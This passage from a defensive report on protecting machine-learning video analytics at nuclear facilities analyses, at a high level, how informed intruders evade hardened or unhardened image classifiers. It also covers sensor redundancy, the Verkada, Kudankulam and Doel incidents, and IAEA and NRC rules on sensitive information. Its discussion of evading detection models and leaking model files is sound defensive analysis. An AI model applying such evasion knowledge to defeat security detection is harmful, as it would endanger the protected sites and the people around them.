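The attacker will pick whichever is higher. The first expression rises with *q* and the second falls, so the defender keeps the higher one as low as possible by making them equal:

$$30.01 + 28.15q = 36.41 - 1.57q$$

$$q = \frac{6.40}{29.72} \approx 0.2153$$

The defender should therefore run the unhardened model 21.53% of the time. Either expression then gives an error rate of 36.07%, which is the value of the game. By the same reasoning, the attacker should use an unhardened substitute 5.28% of the time.

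Now suppose the defender has to disclose which model it runs. The attacker will match its attack to that model, so the defender's error rate will be 58.16% with the unhardened model and 36.41% with the hardened one. The defender therefore chooses the hardened model, and its error rate is 0.34 points higher than it would be if the choice were secret.

A defender might run the weaker, unhardened model because it makes fewer errors to begin with. Without an attack, the unhardened classifiers got 24.22% of pictures wrong and the hardened ones 28.34%. An attacker with a hardened substitute adds 10.62 percentage points to the first figure and 8.07 to the second, so the unhardened model still has a slightly lower total error rate. If the defender counted only the errors that the attack adds, the hardened model would be better against either substitute, and the defender would lose nothing by disclosing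 the choice.

The defender could even publish the figure of 21.53%, because both of the attacker's options yield 36.07% against it. Only the outcome of each random draw has to stay secret, much as Kerckhoffs recommended for keys. Fenaux and colleagues instead require their disclosing defender to commit to one model and announce it, so it loses the 0.34 points by being predictable.

A site would be unwise to copy the random policy, because the gain is small and easily lost. If the defender runs the unhardened model more than 22.7% of the time, which is barely above the optimum, the attacker can cause a higher error rate than the 36.41% possible when the defender always uses the hardened model. Leaks are a greater danger, and any guard or technician who can see which model is running could be the source. An attacker who always knew which model was running would cause an average error rate of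 41.09%, so choosing at random helps only if the chance of such a leak is below about 7%.

### What the cost of disclosure measures

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine attacks on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points, with an average loss of 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. In the other seven cases, the defender lost nothing. The attack in the table above, when used on CIFAR-10, is one of those seven, and the hardened model is the better choice there whatever the attacker does.

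The loss was also small when the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, as a real attacker would, at zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

The attacker in the game learns only whether the model is hardened and still has to prepare the images on a substitute, so these figures do not show that disclosing a whole model would be nearly harmless. An attacker with the parameters could work on the defender's model directly, which would change every number in the table. In the previous section's comparison, that access caused a loss of roughly 17 points for hardened classifiers, many times the largest loss from disclosure in the game.

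The attacker in Fenaux's game also already knows both of the defender's options and all four error rates. *Gaming security by obscurity* distinguishes games of imperfect information, in which players know each other's types but not their secrets, from games of incomplete information, in which they don't know the types either. Fenaux's game is the first kind. An intruder who doesn't know what kind of analytics a site runs, or whether it runs any, is in a game closer to the second kind and has more to gain from a leak.

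Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, while Park and Park conclude that secrecy can harm it. These results are compatible because the image classifiers in the Fenaux game never change, so transparency cannot lead to repairs, which are its only benefit in the Park model. An operator can get some of that benefit by disclosing its video analytics model to its regulator and independent assessors but not to the public.

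### The value of a second sensor

All of these models treat the classifier as the only defence, but a fence can have more than one sensor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site's video analytics detect an intruder with probability 0.9, and so does a vibration sensor on the fence. If the two are independent, meaning that a miss by one says nothing about the chance of a miss by the other, the probability that at least one of them responds is

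$$1 - (1-0.9)(1-0.9) = 0.99$$

An informed intruder then reduces the video figure to 0.3 but has no such advantage over the fence sensor:

$$1 - (1-0.3)(1-0.9) = 0.93$$

Out of 100 intrusions, the number that both sensors miss rises from 1 to 7. That is a serious deterioration, but with video alone the number would have risen from 10 to 70. Hardening the video analytics would still help. If it kept the video detection probability at 0.7 against the same intruder, the combined probability would be 0.97 instead of 0.93.

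The calculation assumes that either sensor can raise an alarm by itself. Some systems require both to respond, which the IAEA calls AND logic, because an animal or a gust of wind is less likely to set off two different sensors at once. The agency warns that this lowers the probability of sensing, and against an informed intruder the reduction is drastic:

| | Video at 0.9 | Video at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
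| Video alone | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Either sensor can raise an alarm | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Both sensors must respond | 0.81 | 0.27 |

A video filter that can suppress the fence sensor's alarms has the same effect as combining the two sensors with AND logic. Together they then protect the site less than the fence sensor would alone.

Letting either sensor raise an alarm also has a drawback, because operators receive the nuisance alarms of both. If the video produces 20 a day and the fence sensor 30, the total could reach 50. The IAEA advises choosing complementary sensors that use different technologies and cover the same area, so that no one method defeats them all.

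### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables or weakens several parts of a system at once. It can make the figure of 0.93 badly misleading, though correlation between the two sensors is only part of the problem. If the fence sensor detects 90% of informed intruders, the combination detects at least 90% of them, no matter how often both sensors miss the same intruder. The greater danger is that whatever lowers the video detection rate also lowers the fence sensor's, and that the 0.9 comes from tests in which this never happened.

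A shared power supply is the simplest example. If it is down during 5% of intrusions, combined detection by the two sensors falls from 0.99 to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. Nearly 6 intrusions in 100 then go undetected instead of 1, and power loss causes 5 of them. A third sensor on the same supply would hardly help, because it would lose power at the same time.

For the most sensitive facilities, the IAEA suggests two off-site power sources in different places, in addition to on-site batteries and standby generators. It also notes that backup supplies need protection because an adversary can use them to reach the protection system. The alarm station should receive a warning if the power fails and can then send guards to the fence, but it receives no warning when a model misses people.

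Sensors that look separate on a site plan can depend on the same network. In a tree-shaped network, one fault can cut off everything on a branch, and the IAEA notes that duplicate equipment on the same branch fails along with the original. It recommends separate communication paths, and considers backup networks more robust if they use different technology and have no connection to the main one. Duplicates that are not separated may be good for safety, where the concern is random breakdowns, but do little for security, because an adversary can attack what they share.

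Shared software is harder to spot. A site might add a second camera system and count it as a second sensor, even though both suppliers fine-tuned the same public base model. The combined probability is the first system's probability plus the chance that the second catches someone the first has missed. If the intruder reduces the first to 0.3, and the second catches only 40% of the people whom the first misses, the result is

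$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58$$

An independent sensor at 0.9 would have given 0.93. Different kinds of sensors can also share software if one program receives all their alarms and decides which to display. An error or altered setting in that program affects every sensor connected to it. Operators can reduce this risk by giving the fence sensor a route to the alarm display that doesn't pass through the video software.

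The person who assesses the alarms is also a shared component. If the operator correctly assesses 80% of genuine alarms, the combined probabilities of 0.99 and 0.93 become detection probabilities of about 0.79 and 0.74. Adding sensors cannot raise detection above 0.80 unless assessment improves.

Operators usually check a fence alarm by looking at the video, which creates another connection between the two sensors. Suppose that the fence sensor responds but the analytics have not marked anyone on the screen. An operator who has learned to trust the software may be quicker to blame the wind. If correct assessment falls from 80% to 60% for these alarms, detection of the informed intruder is

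$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \approx 0.62$$

The video model has then made the fence sensor less effective, even though the two are not technically linked. A site could train its operators not to treat a lack of video detection as evidence that nobody is there, or have them record their own judgement of the picture before they see the software's result.

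## What recorded leaks, insider cases and reconnaissance show

In the previous section's models, the intruder already knows something about a site's defences. Incident records give some idea of how people acquire such knowledge and how long a defender can take to notice. They contain little about commercial availability or supplier documents, because buying a camera or reading a brochure isn't reported as an incident. They are more useful on leaks, insiders and outside observation.

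### The Verkada breach of 2021

Verkada, a Californian company, sells security cameras that connect to the internet and store their video with a cloud provider. Customers view and configure the cameras through a website. A feature called People Analytics lets them search recorded images of people by face or by traits such as clothing colour.

On 8 March 2021, an intruder got into Verkada's customer support systems and from there into customers' cameras. The US Department of Justice sued Verkada in 2024 after a referral from the Federal Trade Commission. According to the department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), the intruder could reach more than 150,000 live cameras. The intruder copied several gigabytes of data, including floor plans of customers' sites and maps of device locations, ran searches with Verkada's People Analytics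 feature and sent commands to some cameras. Verkada found out only after the intruder had told the press and a news organization asked the company for comment.

The company's own incident report, Verkada's *Summary* (2021), differs from the complaint in several places:

| | Department of Justice | Verkada |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras within the intruder's reach | More than 150,000 | No figure |
| Cameras the intruder accessed | Thousands | At most 4,530 |
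| Longest viewing of one camera | Upwards of 90 minutes | No more than 90 minutes |
| Scrambled copies of passwords | Taken | No evidence of access |
| People Analytics searches | Some | 15, in five organizations |

The two accounts of the cameras are broadly consistent, since the intruder could reach far more cameras than they opened. No court has settled the other differences, because Verkada agreed to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), in which it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Verkada's figures are also partly estimates, because its logs had too little detail to show how much live video the intruder watched, and the company assumed the worst case.

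Verkada had received warnings. In December 2020, a different intruder took over one of its servers, and its cloud provider told the company more than two weeks later. The logs were again too poor for investigators to tell whether any data had been taken. According to the complaint, two outside firms then pointed out security gaps that Verkada failed to close before March.

The 15 searches are the most interesting detail for video analytics because they show that the intruder could run a supplier's software on customers' video and read the results, which comes close to query access. However, the intruder searched for images of people, and nothing suggests that they were looking for the software's errors. The complaint's list of stolen data does not include any model parameters, and neither the FTC nor Verkada names a nuclear site among the customers.

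The commands sent to cameras raise the possibility of tampering. Verkada says they went to 25 cameras and gathered only basic information. It compared the firmware on its customers' devices with the expected versions, before and after restarting them all, and reported no sign of tampering with stored video. An operator of video analytics should be able to check its model files and detection settings in the same way, using a reference copy that the supplier cannot alter. An altered model could be worse than a copied one, because staff would continue to rely on it.

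A supplier's breach can also expose many sites at once. The intruder in the Verkada breach viewed images from 97 customers, less than 2% of the total, but could have gone much further. One of those customers, the software company Okta, wrote in *A CSO's perspective on the recent Verkada cyber attack* (2021) that the breach affected five of its cameras and none of its other systems. The Security Management article *Could It Happen Here?* describes companies reassessing how they separate their networks and check users' identities after the breach. A nuclear operator could also ask what the supplier's support staff can reach, and whether the site can disconnect them when it doesn't need their help.

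Under the order, Verkada must run a security programme for 20 years and pay for independent assessments every two years. The $2.95 million penalty was for its marketing emails, not the breach. The order's definition of protected customer information covers floor plans and camera locations but does not mention trained models or detection settings. An operator that wants its supplier to protect those will probably have to name them in the contract, whatever formal duties already apply.

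### The Kudankulam intrusion of 2019

On 4 September 2019, India's national computer emergency team told the operator of the Kudankulam nuclear power plant that it had found malware on one of the operator's systems. The infected computer belonged to a user on an internet-connected administrative network, according to the operator's statement in Rediff (2019).

The public learned of the infection 54 days later, on 28 October, and only through social media. According to Samuel and Sharma's *Kudankulam* (2019), the plant at first denied the reports, and some people wrongly linked the infection to a reactor shutdown the week before. *An Indian Nuclear Power Plant Suffered a Cyberattack* (Stanford FSI, 2019) quotes plant officials as saying that Indian nuclear plants were "stand alone" and not connected to the internet. That may have been true of the control systems, but the administrative network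 was online. The operator confirmed the infection on 30 October.

*Kudankulam cyberattack no threat to plant operations, minister confirms* (World Nuclear News, 2019) reported that two government bodies investigated and concluded that the software had not spread beyond the administrative network. The plant's control and instrumentation system is not connected to that network. This is the best-established part of the case, although it rests on the government's own investigation.

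It is much less clear what the attackers took. When a member of parliament asked about the data they had accessed and reportedly put on a website, the government replied only that the affected system held data "related to administrative function" (India's Department of Atomic Energy, *Cyber Attack on KKNPP*, 2019). NDTV describes the software as a tool for surveillance and data collection, so theft is at least plausible. The government has not listed the affected files or named the attackers in its replies to parliament.

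An intrusion into an administrative network is less of a threat to the reactor than to the site's physical protection. Such a network can hold purchase orders, contracts and staff lists, from which an intruder might learn which video analytics a site has bought and who maintains them. There is no public evidence that Kudankulam's network held such documents. Operators elsewhere can still check where their own copies are kept and move the sensitive ones off any internet-connected network.

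A second reply from India's Department of Atomic Energy, *Cyber Attack on Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant* (2019), reports that the authorities then tightened the administrative network's connections, restricted removable media, and blocked websites and addresses linked to malicious activity. These steps make another infection less likely but don't protect information that has already leaked, so an operator in that position has to decide which of its secrets to treat as known.

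In *Safety of Nuclear Power Stations* (2023), India's Department of Atomic Energy states that the country's security-critical systems use custom hardware and software designed in-house and subject to regulatory checks, "thereby making them resistant to cyber security threats". Building in-house keeps a product off the open market, but the department gives no test results, and it says the attack did not reach the plant's control systems because they are isolated. The claim would need separate evidence for video analytics, since a model that nobody else owns can still share errors with public ones.

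### The Doel 4 sabotage of 2014

Doel 4, a reactor that Electrabel operates in northern Belgium, shut down automatically on 5 August 2014 after serious damage to its steam turbine, in a non-nuclear part of the plant. The Belgian nuclear regulator concluded that the cause was probably a "voluntary manual intervention" (quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, 2014).

The evidence that this was an insider attack is strong but circumstantial. World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported that regulators suspected a deliberate act by a worker. An Electrabel spokesman said that no outsider had entered the plant, but declined to say whether an employee was responsible, according to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014). VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* describes a terrorism theory that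 investigators took seriously at the time, but the inquiry never confirmed it and ended inconclusively after seven years, as The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports. Neither the person responsible nor the motive has been identified.

VRT NWS gives an estimate of €30 million for repairing the damage, and Power Engineering reported that the outage could cost Electrabel €40 million a month in income. The reactor restarted on 19 December, so at that rate the lost income would have come to about €180 million. Electrabel's own account, *Doel 4*, also mentions psychological and social consequences for its employees, who had to go on working together without knowing who had caused the damage.

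Video analytics at a fence would have been of little use here, however secret or well hardened. They detect people where nobody should be, and an employee with permission to be in a building does not stand out. An insider who plans to do the damage personally may not need to know anything about the software.

Insiders could also damage the analytics by passing the model to someone else or changing its settings. Doel shows that an operator cannot rule out a deliberate act by someone with legitimate access, and that investigators may be unable to identify the person even when the damage is obvious. Copying a file leaves them much less to investigate than a wrecked turbine. Doel did not involve either kind of damage to analytics, however, so it is not evidence that employees leak model files.

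Electrabel added security measures afterwards, and the regulator imposed stricter ones on every Belgian nuclear power station, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. The equivalent for video analytics would be to limit how many people can export a model or change its detection settings, require a second person's approval for either, and keep a record of both that the people involved cannot edit. The record can also clear honest staff who come under suspicion.

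### Drone reports from US nuclear sites

In October 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released a log of drone reports from the facilities it regulates, after a publication requested it under freedom of information law. Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*, counted 67 reports between February 2024 and March 2026, from 28 sites in 17 states. Most of the incidents happened after dark. No entry identifies who was flying the drone, and all are marked "Closed Unresolved".

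None of the 67 reported sightings is evidence that anyone was testing video analytics, because a hobbyist, a surveyor, a journalist or a spy could each have led to the same entry.

Reporting of suspicious drone flights was voluntary until the end of 2023 (NRC, 2024). Since January 2024, operators have had to report such flights within four hours of discovering them. A count that starts in early 2024 therefore can't be sensibly compared with earlier years, so the total doesn't show that drone flights have become more common.

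Nearly half of the reports, 33 of the 67, fall between 3 December 2024 and 24 January 2025, a daily rate more than ten times that of the rest of the period. The War Zone's *Nuclear Power Plants Report Massive Uptick In Drone Sightings* (2024) gives NRC figures of 15 reports from the start of that year to 10 December, which had risen to 26 by 17 December. During the same weeks, people all over New Jersey were watching the sky for mysterious drones. New Jersey 101.5's *New FBI files revive the great NJ drone mystery of 2024* reports that the FBI received more than 5,000 tips, and that federal officials said the sightings included legal drones, planes, helicopters and stars.

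Guards at nuclear sites are presumably better observers than the general public, and some entries describe more than lights in the dark. But public excitement could still have raised the number of reports by making guards more alert to lights they would otherwise have ignored and by encouraging more people to fly drones. A reader of the log cannot separate these effects from a real increase in hostile flights.

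The number of reports also doesn't measure how many drones or people were involved. In September 2025, one site filed three reports within a week, some of them about several drones, and a single person may have been behind all of them or none.

### Handling suspected reconnaissance

Hostile reconnaissance is the study of a site by someone planning to attack it. Most of what looks like reconnaissance has a harmless explanation, and the operator usually never learns which events were hostile. Good practice therefore cannot depend on knowing anyone's intentions.

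The response to a drone sighting begins with reporting it. Under the NRC's rule, these reports go to the NRC, the aviation authority, the FBI and the local police (*Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security*, NRC, 2025). Each of these bodies may know something that the site doesn't, such as whether someone had permission to fly. Moltzen notes that in some cases the site could not reach the aviation authority or did not contact the FBI, so it helps to check beforehand that the contact details work at night. A report is more useful if it separates what the witness saw from what they concluded, because an observation such as "three moving lights" remains true even if the lights turn out to belong to an aeroplane.

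Reports should cover more than drones. The NRC's *Security Advisories 2024* (2024) lists a December 2024 notice about an attempt to acquire sensitive information from a licensee's staff. Only the notice's title is public, and the notice concerns the rules for radioactive materials, not reactors in particular. An intruder could learn more by asking staff about a site's cameras than by flying a drone over the roof, and staff are less likely to report such questions if they think only dramatic events count.

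The next step is to link separate events. On one evening in September 2025, two nuclear plants in the same state reported drones. Neither plant could have learned of the other's sighting from its own log, but the NRC receives both reports and can compare them. It is unknown whether the NRC found a connection, because nearly all the entries are marked as open pending its review.

An operator can do the same on a smaller scale by keeping sightings, odd enquiries, breach notices from suppliers and unexplained changes to camera settings in a single log that one person reads in full. After the Verkada breach, for example, customers reported more attempts to trick them into revealing information, so a site whose supplier has just had a breach has good reason to take strange emails about its cameras more seriously.

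Coincidences are common, however. Suppose that a site records 10 drone sightings and 10 odd enquiries a year, all unrelated and spread at random. There are 100 possible pairs of a sighting and an enquiry, and the chance that the two events in a pair fall within three days of each other is about 7/365. The expected number of such pairs is

$$10 \times 10 \times \frac{7}{365} \approx 1.9$$

The site should therefore expect about two suspicious-looking coincidences a year by chance, and more if harmless events cluster, as the sightings did in December 2024. A shared detail, such as the same vehicle or the same unusual question, is much better evidence of a link than timing.

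Months after the sabotage at Doel, Belgian prosecutors opened an inquiry into a drone flight over the plant. Around that time, people had seen about 20 unidentified drones over French nuclear plants. Energy Daily reported the flight and the sabotage in the same article, which makes it tempting to connect them, but it did not say that anyone had done so. The public should not assume a link, though investigators should consider one.

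The last part of defensive practice is to review what outsiders can observe, which need not wait for an incident. Staff look at the site from public places and in recent aerial pictures, and they read the operator's and its suppliers' publications as a stranger would. It helps if some of them did not design the protection system, because a designer knows what everything is and may not notice how much a newcomer could guess. The findings are sensitive and need the same protection as other security documents.

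For each finding, the operator can remove it from view, change what it reveals or accept that an intruder may know it. A supplier's published account of a project may be easy to withdraw, but the type of camera on a pole is not worth hiding if anyone can photograph it. The operator can carry out the same review after an unexplained drone flight. They may never find out who flew the drone, but they can work out what a camera at that height would have recorded and whether any of the site's protection depends on nobody having seen those things.

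If a drone over the site could photograph something useful to an intruder, the site has a weakness whether or not that drone was hostile. Video analytics are less exposed to this than fences or buildings, because an aerial picture may show where a camera is but not what its model would miss.

### Cases missing from the public record

An incident enters the public record only if someone detects it and then someone publishes it. The expected number of recorded cases of a given kind is therefore

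$$R = N \times d \times p$$

where $N$ is the number that actually happened, $d$ is the probability of detecting one, and $p$ is the probability that a detected one becomes public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been 20 breaches at suppliers and 20 cases of insiders passing on information. If victims detect half of the breaches and 80% of those become public, the record will contain 8 breaches. If they detect a tenth of the insider cases and publish a fifth of those, it will contain 0.4. A reader who counted cases would conclude that breaches at suppliers were 20 times as common, when the true numbers were equal.

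The real cases suggest that the record is strongly biased toward incidents that were disclosed or caused visible disruption. The Verkada intruder told the press. News of the Kudankulam infection came out on social media while the operator was still silent. The sabotage at Doel stopped a reactor. The drone log exists because of a reporting rule and became public because a publication asked for it. Someone who quietly copied a site's model files and told nobody would probably not have come to light in any of these ways.

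Secrecy keeps further cases out of the public record. In December 2024, the NRC sent operators an advisory about recent drone flights over their facilities, and it withholds the text from the public as security-related information (NRC, 2024). It has good reasons for this, but outsiders see a list of unresolved sightings without whatever analysis accompanied it.

The public record can therefore show that a kind of exposure is possible, but the number of published cases is weak evidence of which kind is most likely. An operator has more to go on than the public because it receives its regulator's confidential advisories and holds its own logs. It also has some control over $d$. Verkada's investigators twice found logs missing, and a site that doesn't record who opens its model files will have no insider cases to report, even if some have occurred.

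## What official rules require operators and suppliers to protect

An operator's duty to record who opens its model files depends largely on whether those files count as sensitive information. The IAEA's definition covers information "in whatever form, including software" if its unauthorized disclosure, modification, destruction or denial of use could compromise nuclear security. A model file that meets this definition qualifies even if it isn't marked secret.

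The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015) is apparently still the current international guide to protecting such information. Its intended replacement, the IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), was a near-final draft in October 2025, awaiting editing and a deputy director general's decision on whether it needed more consultation. GRS's *NST070*, a status page from a German nuclear safety organization, showed the draft at the same stage in February 2026, and a conference paper that was online in June 2026 still called it a draft. A limited search found no final edition, so the new wording could change.

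*Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, by StJohn-Green and a co-author, argues that the 2015 guide treats information like nuclear material, which is secure as long as it stays in the safe, although a thief can copy information without removing anything. They prefer the draft because it gives more weight to integrity (keeping information accurate and complete) and availability (keeping it usable), alongside confidentiality. The contrast is somewhat overdrawn, since the IAEA's description of the 2015 guide mentions all three.

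Both guides are non-binding, so a state has to turn them into law, regulation or licence conditions. The state also decides which information counts as sensitive.

### Applying the definition to a model and its data

The draft explicitly covers software and camera systems but does not mention trained models or training data. The table separates what the IAEA states from what a reader has to infer for video analytics.

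| Item | Stated in the IAEA draft | Inference for video analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | The code that runs alarms and surveillance cameras is sensitive | Parameters determine what the software detects, so they are sensitive too |
| Training footage | Camera locations and personal information can be sensitive | Footage from the site reveals both |
| Alarm thresholds | Set points are sensitive if they affect functions with high consequences | Detection thresholds qualify if changing them could hide an intruder |
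| Configuration files | The types and locations of sensors and cameras are confidential | A file listing cameras and detection zones contains the same information |
| Test results | Vulnerability assessments and detailed results of security exercises are confidential | Results of testing the analytics at the site need little interpretation to qualify |
| Maintenance records | Maintenance and testing programmes for sensors and cameras are confidential | Logs of individual faults and repairs belong with them |

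The case for including model parameters is strong, but it rests on an analogy. The IAEA gives the example of a calibration table that converts sensor readings into usable values. If altering the table could have serious consequences, the readings, the table, the conversion algorithm and any associated set points all count as sensitive. A model similarly converts pixels into alarms. But the IAEA's example concerns the safe control of a reactor, and a state might reasonably treat a camera at the fence as less critical.

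Under the draft, authorities should also consider attacks designed to mislead "human or machine based decision making", which describes evasion well. An intruder who misleads a model from in front of the camera arguably creates false information without changing any file, though the IAEA does not discuss that case.

The draft's annex lists only availability as a reason to protect the code that runs cameras and alarms, because cameras cannot detect anyone without working code. It also states that its reasons are examples and that most information needs more than one kind of protection. For a trained model, protecting integrity is probably the most important, since staff would keep relying on an altered model.

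Several thousand frames of training footage from every camera can reveal the system's coverage, its blind spots and the guards' habits, even though a single frame may show nothing that a passer-by could not see. The IAEA warns that a collection of harmless items can become sensitive when the connections between them would help an adversary. The footage also shows employees, so privacy law may restrict its use even where security rules do not.

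The draft also treats historical information as sensitive if it is still relevant. This may include a retired model if its replacement shares the same base model and many of the same errors. An operator who deletes surplus copies of the current model may therefore still be exposed if last year's model remains on a contractor's laptop.

### Choosing a level of protection

Once an operator has identified a sensitive file, someone has to decide how strictly to protect it. The IAEA recommends that a national authority specify who makes this decision and base the scheme on the consequences of a compromise. Its sample scheme has three levels, which correspond to how much damage the information could help an adversary cause at a facility:

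- Restricted information could help someone cause significant damage.
- Confidential information could help a group cause serious damage.
- Secret information could help an adversary cause grave damage.

By this reasoning, the same model could need different classification levels at two sites. A leak does more harm where the model can suppress other sensors' alarms than where it can only raise its own, so the classification has to account for the model's role in the protection system.

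Staff cannot tell from a traditional secrecy label whether their main task is to prevent a file from being leaked or from being changed. One option in the draft is to give confidentiality, integrity and availability separate levels. A lightly customized commercial model might then be rated low for confidentiality but high for integrity. The IAEA says such labels may be too complicated for users and suggests that software could manage them behind a simpler display.

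Setting the classification level too high makes the operator spend more than necessary and can conflict with transparency policies. Setting it too low is hard to correct, because a stricter label has little effect once the information has spread. The operator therefore needs to classify the video analytics design before inviting bids, since tender papers may go to several companies that don't win the contract. The IAEA advises handling the information cautiously until it has been classified.

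### Need-to-know access and separation of duties

Need to know means that people receive only the information their work requires. An alarm station operator has to see detections but does not need a copy of the model, and an engineer who labels training footage does not need the patrol schedule. A related principle, least privilege, limits what a person or program can do with a system. For example, a technician may be allowed to restart a camera but not to change its threshold.

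The IAEA recommends that operators keep lists of people with access, set how long each authorization lasts and withdraw it when someone changes jobs. These lists can have a substantial effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person with access has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking the model, deliberately or by accident, and that these chances are independent. The probability of at least one leak among *n* people over *t* years is

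$$1 - 0.995^{nt}$$

With 40 people on the list, the probability is about 18% in one year and 87% over ten. If the operator reduces the list to eight, it falls to about 4% and 33%. Limiting access is worthwhile, but even a short list leaves a considerable risk over the life of a camera system.

Separation of duties prevents one person from completing a critical task alone. The IAEA describes a version called the two-person rule, which divides a critical function into two parts that need separate authorizations. For video analytics, one person could train a new model, another could test and approve it, and a third could control the record of changes so that neither of the others could hide a bad result. If a small site lacks three people with the right skills, its regulator or another site run by the same operator could provide the tester.

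The draft also recommends independent systems that detect unusual data transfers, such as those that are very large or happen at odd hours. Transfer size is a poor warning sign of model theft, because a model that runs inside a camera can be smaller than a short video clip. Monitoring access to the model's files would be more useful than watching for large downloads.

*Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organization, supports this much attention to insider controls. It reports that insiders took part in nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. This is not an estimate of the share of all attacks that involve insiders, since many cases may be undocumented. The paper also describes how Belgium expanded surveillance and its use of two-person and three-person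 rules after the Doel sabotage.

### Supplier contracts

A supplier of video analytics may hold anything from no sensitive information to a complete copy of the site's footage. The IAEA allows states to directly regulate companies that hold sensitive information. It also recommends controls, through contracts if necessary, for companies that hold none but whose products could affect the security of such information. Its examples include a vendor of security equipment and a cloud provider that processes encrypted data it cannot read.

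A company that sells a finished camera system would probably need only contractual controls. A company that takes away footage to fine-tune a model holds sensitive information and could be regulated directly. An operator can partly avoid this by having the supplier fine-tune the model on the operator's own computers, though the supplier's staff would still need permission to see the footage.

The IAEA recommends that suppliers with access to sensitive information sign a non-disclosure agreement, name a contact person for security and maintain protection broadly equivalent to the operator's own. The contract should also let the operator or the authorities inspect the supplier's premises regularly. The operator remains responsible for checking that the supplier complies.

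National law may not reach foreign suppliers. The IAEA suggests that states sign agreements to protect each other's information, require a local presence or rely on stronger contracts. A video analytics company may sell cameras in one country, label footage in another and train its models in a third, so a contract that covers only the company selling the cameras could leave out most of the work.

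The draft does not contain contract clauses for machine learning, so an operator has to work them out from its general principles. Several seem particularly useful:

- The supplier may not use the site's footage to improve products for other customers.
- The contract treats the fine-tuned parameters, detection settings and test results as the operator's sensitive information.
- The supplier names every subcontractor with access and applies the same terms to them.
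- The supplier reports breaches promptly, including breaches of its own systems that may not have affected the site.
- The supplier tells the operator before it changes the base model and provides a way to verify the new file.

The restriction on reusing footage is easy to overlook. If a supplier adds the site's pictures to its general training data, every later customer could receive a model that carries some of what it learned from them. The model might not reveal the pictures, but the operator could no longer withdraw the information or know who had a model trained on it.

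### Return and destruction

The IAEA recommends keeping sensitive information only as long as necessary, apart from records that the state needs to archive. Destroyed information should stay unrecoverable by any available means for as long as it remains sensitive. If that could be decades, the destruction method should be one that experts expect to hold for that long. The draft's paragraphs on third parties do not specify what happens to data when a contract ends, so the contract has to specify this.

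A clause requiring the supplier to return the original footage should also cover labelled copies, intermediate versions of the model, final parameters, test reports and backups. Otherwise, the supplier may keep a copy of the footage and still have the model it trained on it. Deleting the footage does not remove what the model has learned from it. The operator also has to erase or destroy the storage in old cameras before reselling them or sending them for repair.

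The operator may need some of this material, because without the old test footage it cannot check whether a new model misses people the previous one detected. A sensible arrangement is for the supplier to return one complete copy, destroy the rest, and confirm in writing that it has done so. The operator can check this through an inspection, which can reveal careless storage and missing deletion records but cannot prove that no hidden copy exists.

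### US rules on Safeguards Information

In the United States, an operator's duties come mainly from the NRC's regulations in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. NTI (2025) reported that executive orders had directed a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules, including those on security, so operators and suppliers need to check the current wording.

As the text stood in early 2025, section 73.22 protected Safeguards Information at power reactors and certain other facilities. This is information about physical protection that the government does not classify as a national secret but still protects from disclosure. The category includes:

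- the site's overall security plan
- alarm system layouts showing intrusion detectors and assessment equipment that the public could not easily discern
- patrol routes and schedules
- passwords that are integral to the physical security system
- other site-specific analyses and details whose disclosure could significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage

The section did not name trained models. A configuration file that maps every camera and detection zone very probably resembled an alarm system layout closely enough to qualify for protection. Fine-tuned parameters and alarm thresholds were less certain to qualify, because they had to meet the test for other site-specific information. A general model that the supplier sold to every customer would not reveal anything specific to the site. These readings of the section are inferences, and an operator in doubt would have to ask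 the NRC.

Section 73.21 required anyone who produced, received or acquired Safeguards Information to protect it, whether operator or supplier. Section 73.22 generally limited access to people who had an established need to know, had undergone an FBI criminal history check and had been found trustworthy and reliable. Computers that processed the information could not connect to a network accessible to unauthorized users. If site footage or parameters qualified as Safeguards Information, a supplier could not simply upload them to its usual cloud service for training.

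These requirements could deter some suppliers from bidding. An operator might therefore prefer to keep the site's settings and footage on a restricted system and let the supplier develop the general software normally.

The US standard for destroying information was weaker than the one in the IAEA draft. The US standard required a method that prevented reconstruction by means available to the public at large. The IAEA considers any means available while the information remains sensitive, which would include the methods of a well-equipped intelligence service. Section 73.22 did usefully require that a computer that had processed Safeguards Information contain no recoverable copies of it before returning to ordinary use.

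### US rules on digital systems

As of early 2025, Section 73.54 required nuclear power plant operators to provide high assurance that digital systems supporting safety, security and emergency preparedness were adequately protected against cyber attacks. The rule applied whether or not a system contained Safeguards Information. Operators had to prevent attacks from harming the confidentiality or integrity of data and software, denying access to them, or disrupting the systems' operation.

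The section did not mention video analytics, but software that raises or filters intrusion alarms clearly supports a security function. The operator also had to evaluate modifications to protected systems before making them. A retrained model or a new detection threshold could reasonably count as a modification, even if the camera and the rest of its software stayed the same.

Section 73.54 is a poor fit for evasion because an intruder can mislead a model by changing the scene in front of the camera, without breaking into a computer. The duty to detect that intruder came from section 73.55, which required power plants to be able to detect and assess unauthorized people at all times. Compliance with the rules on information and cyber security does not show that the analytics work, because an operator could keep every file confidential and every server secure while its cameras still missed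 an intruder.

### Revising the physical protection recommendations

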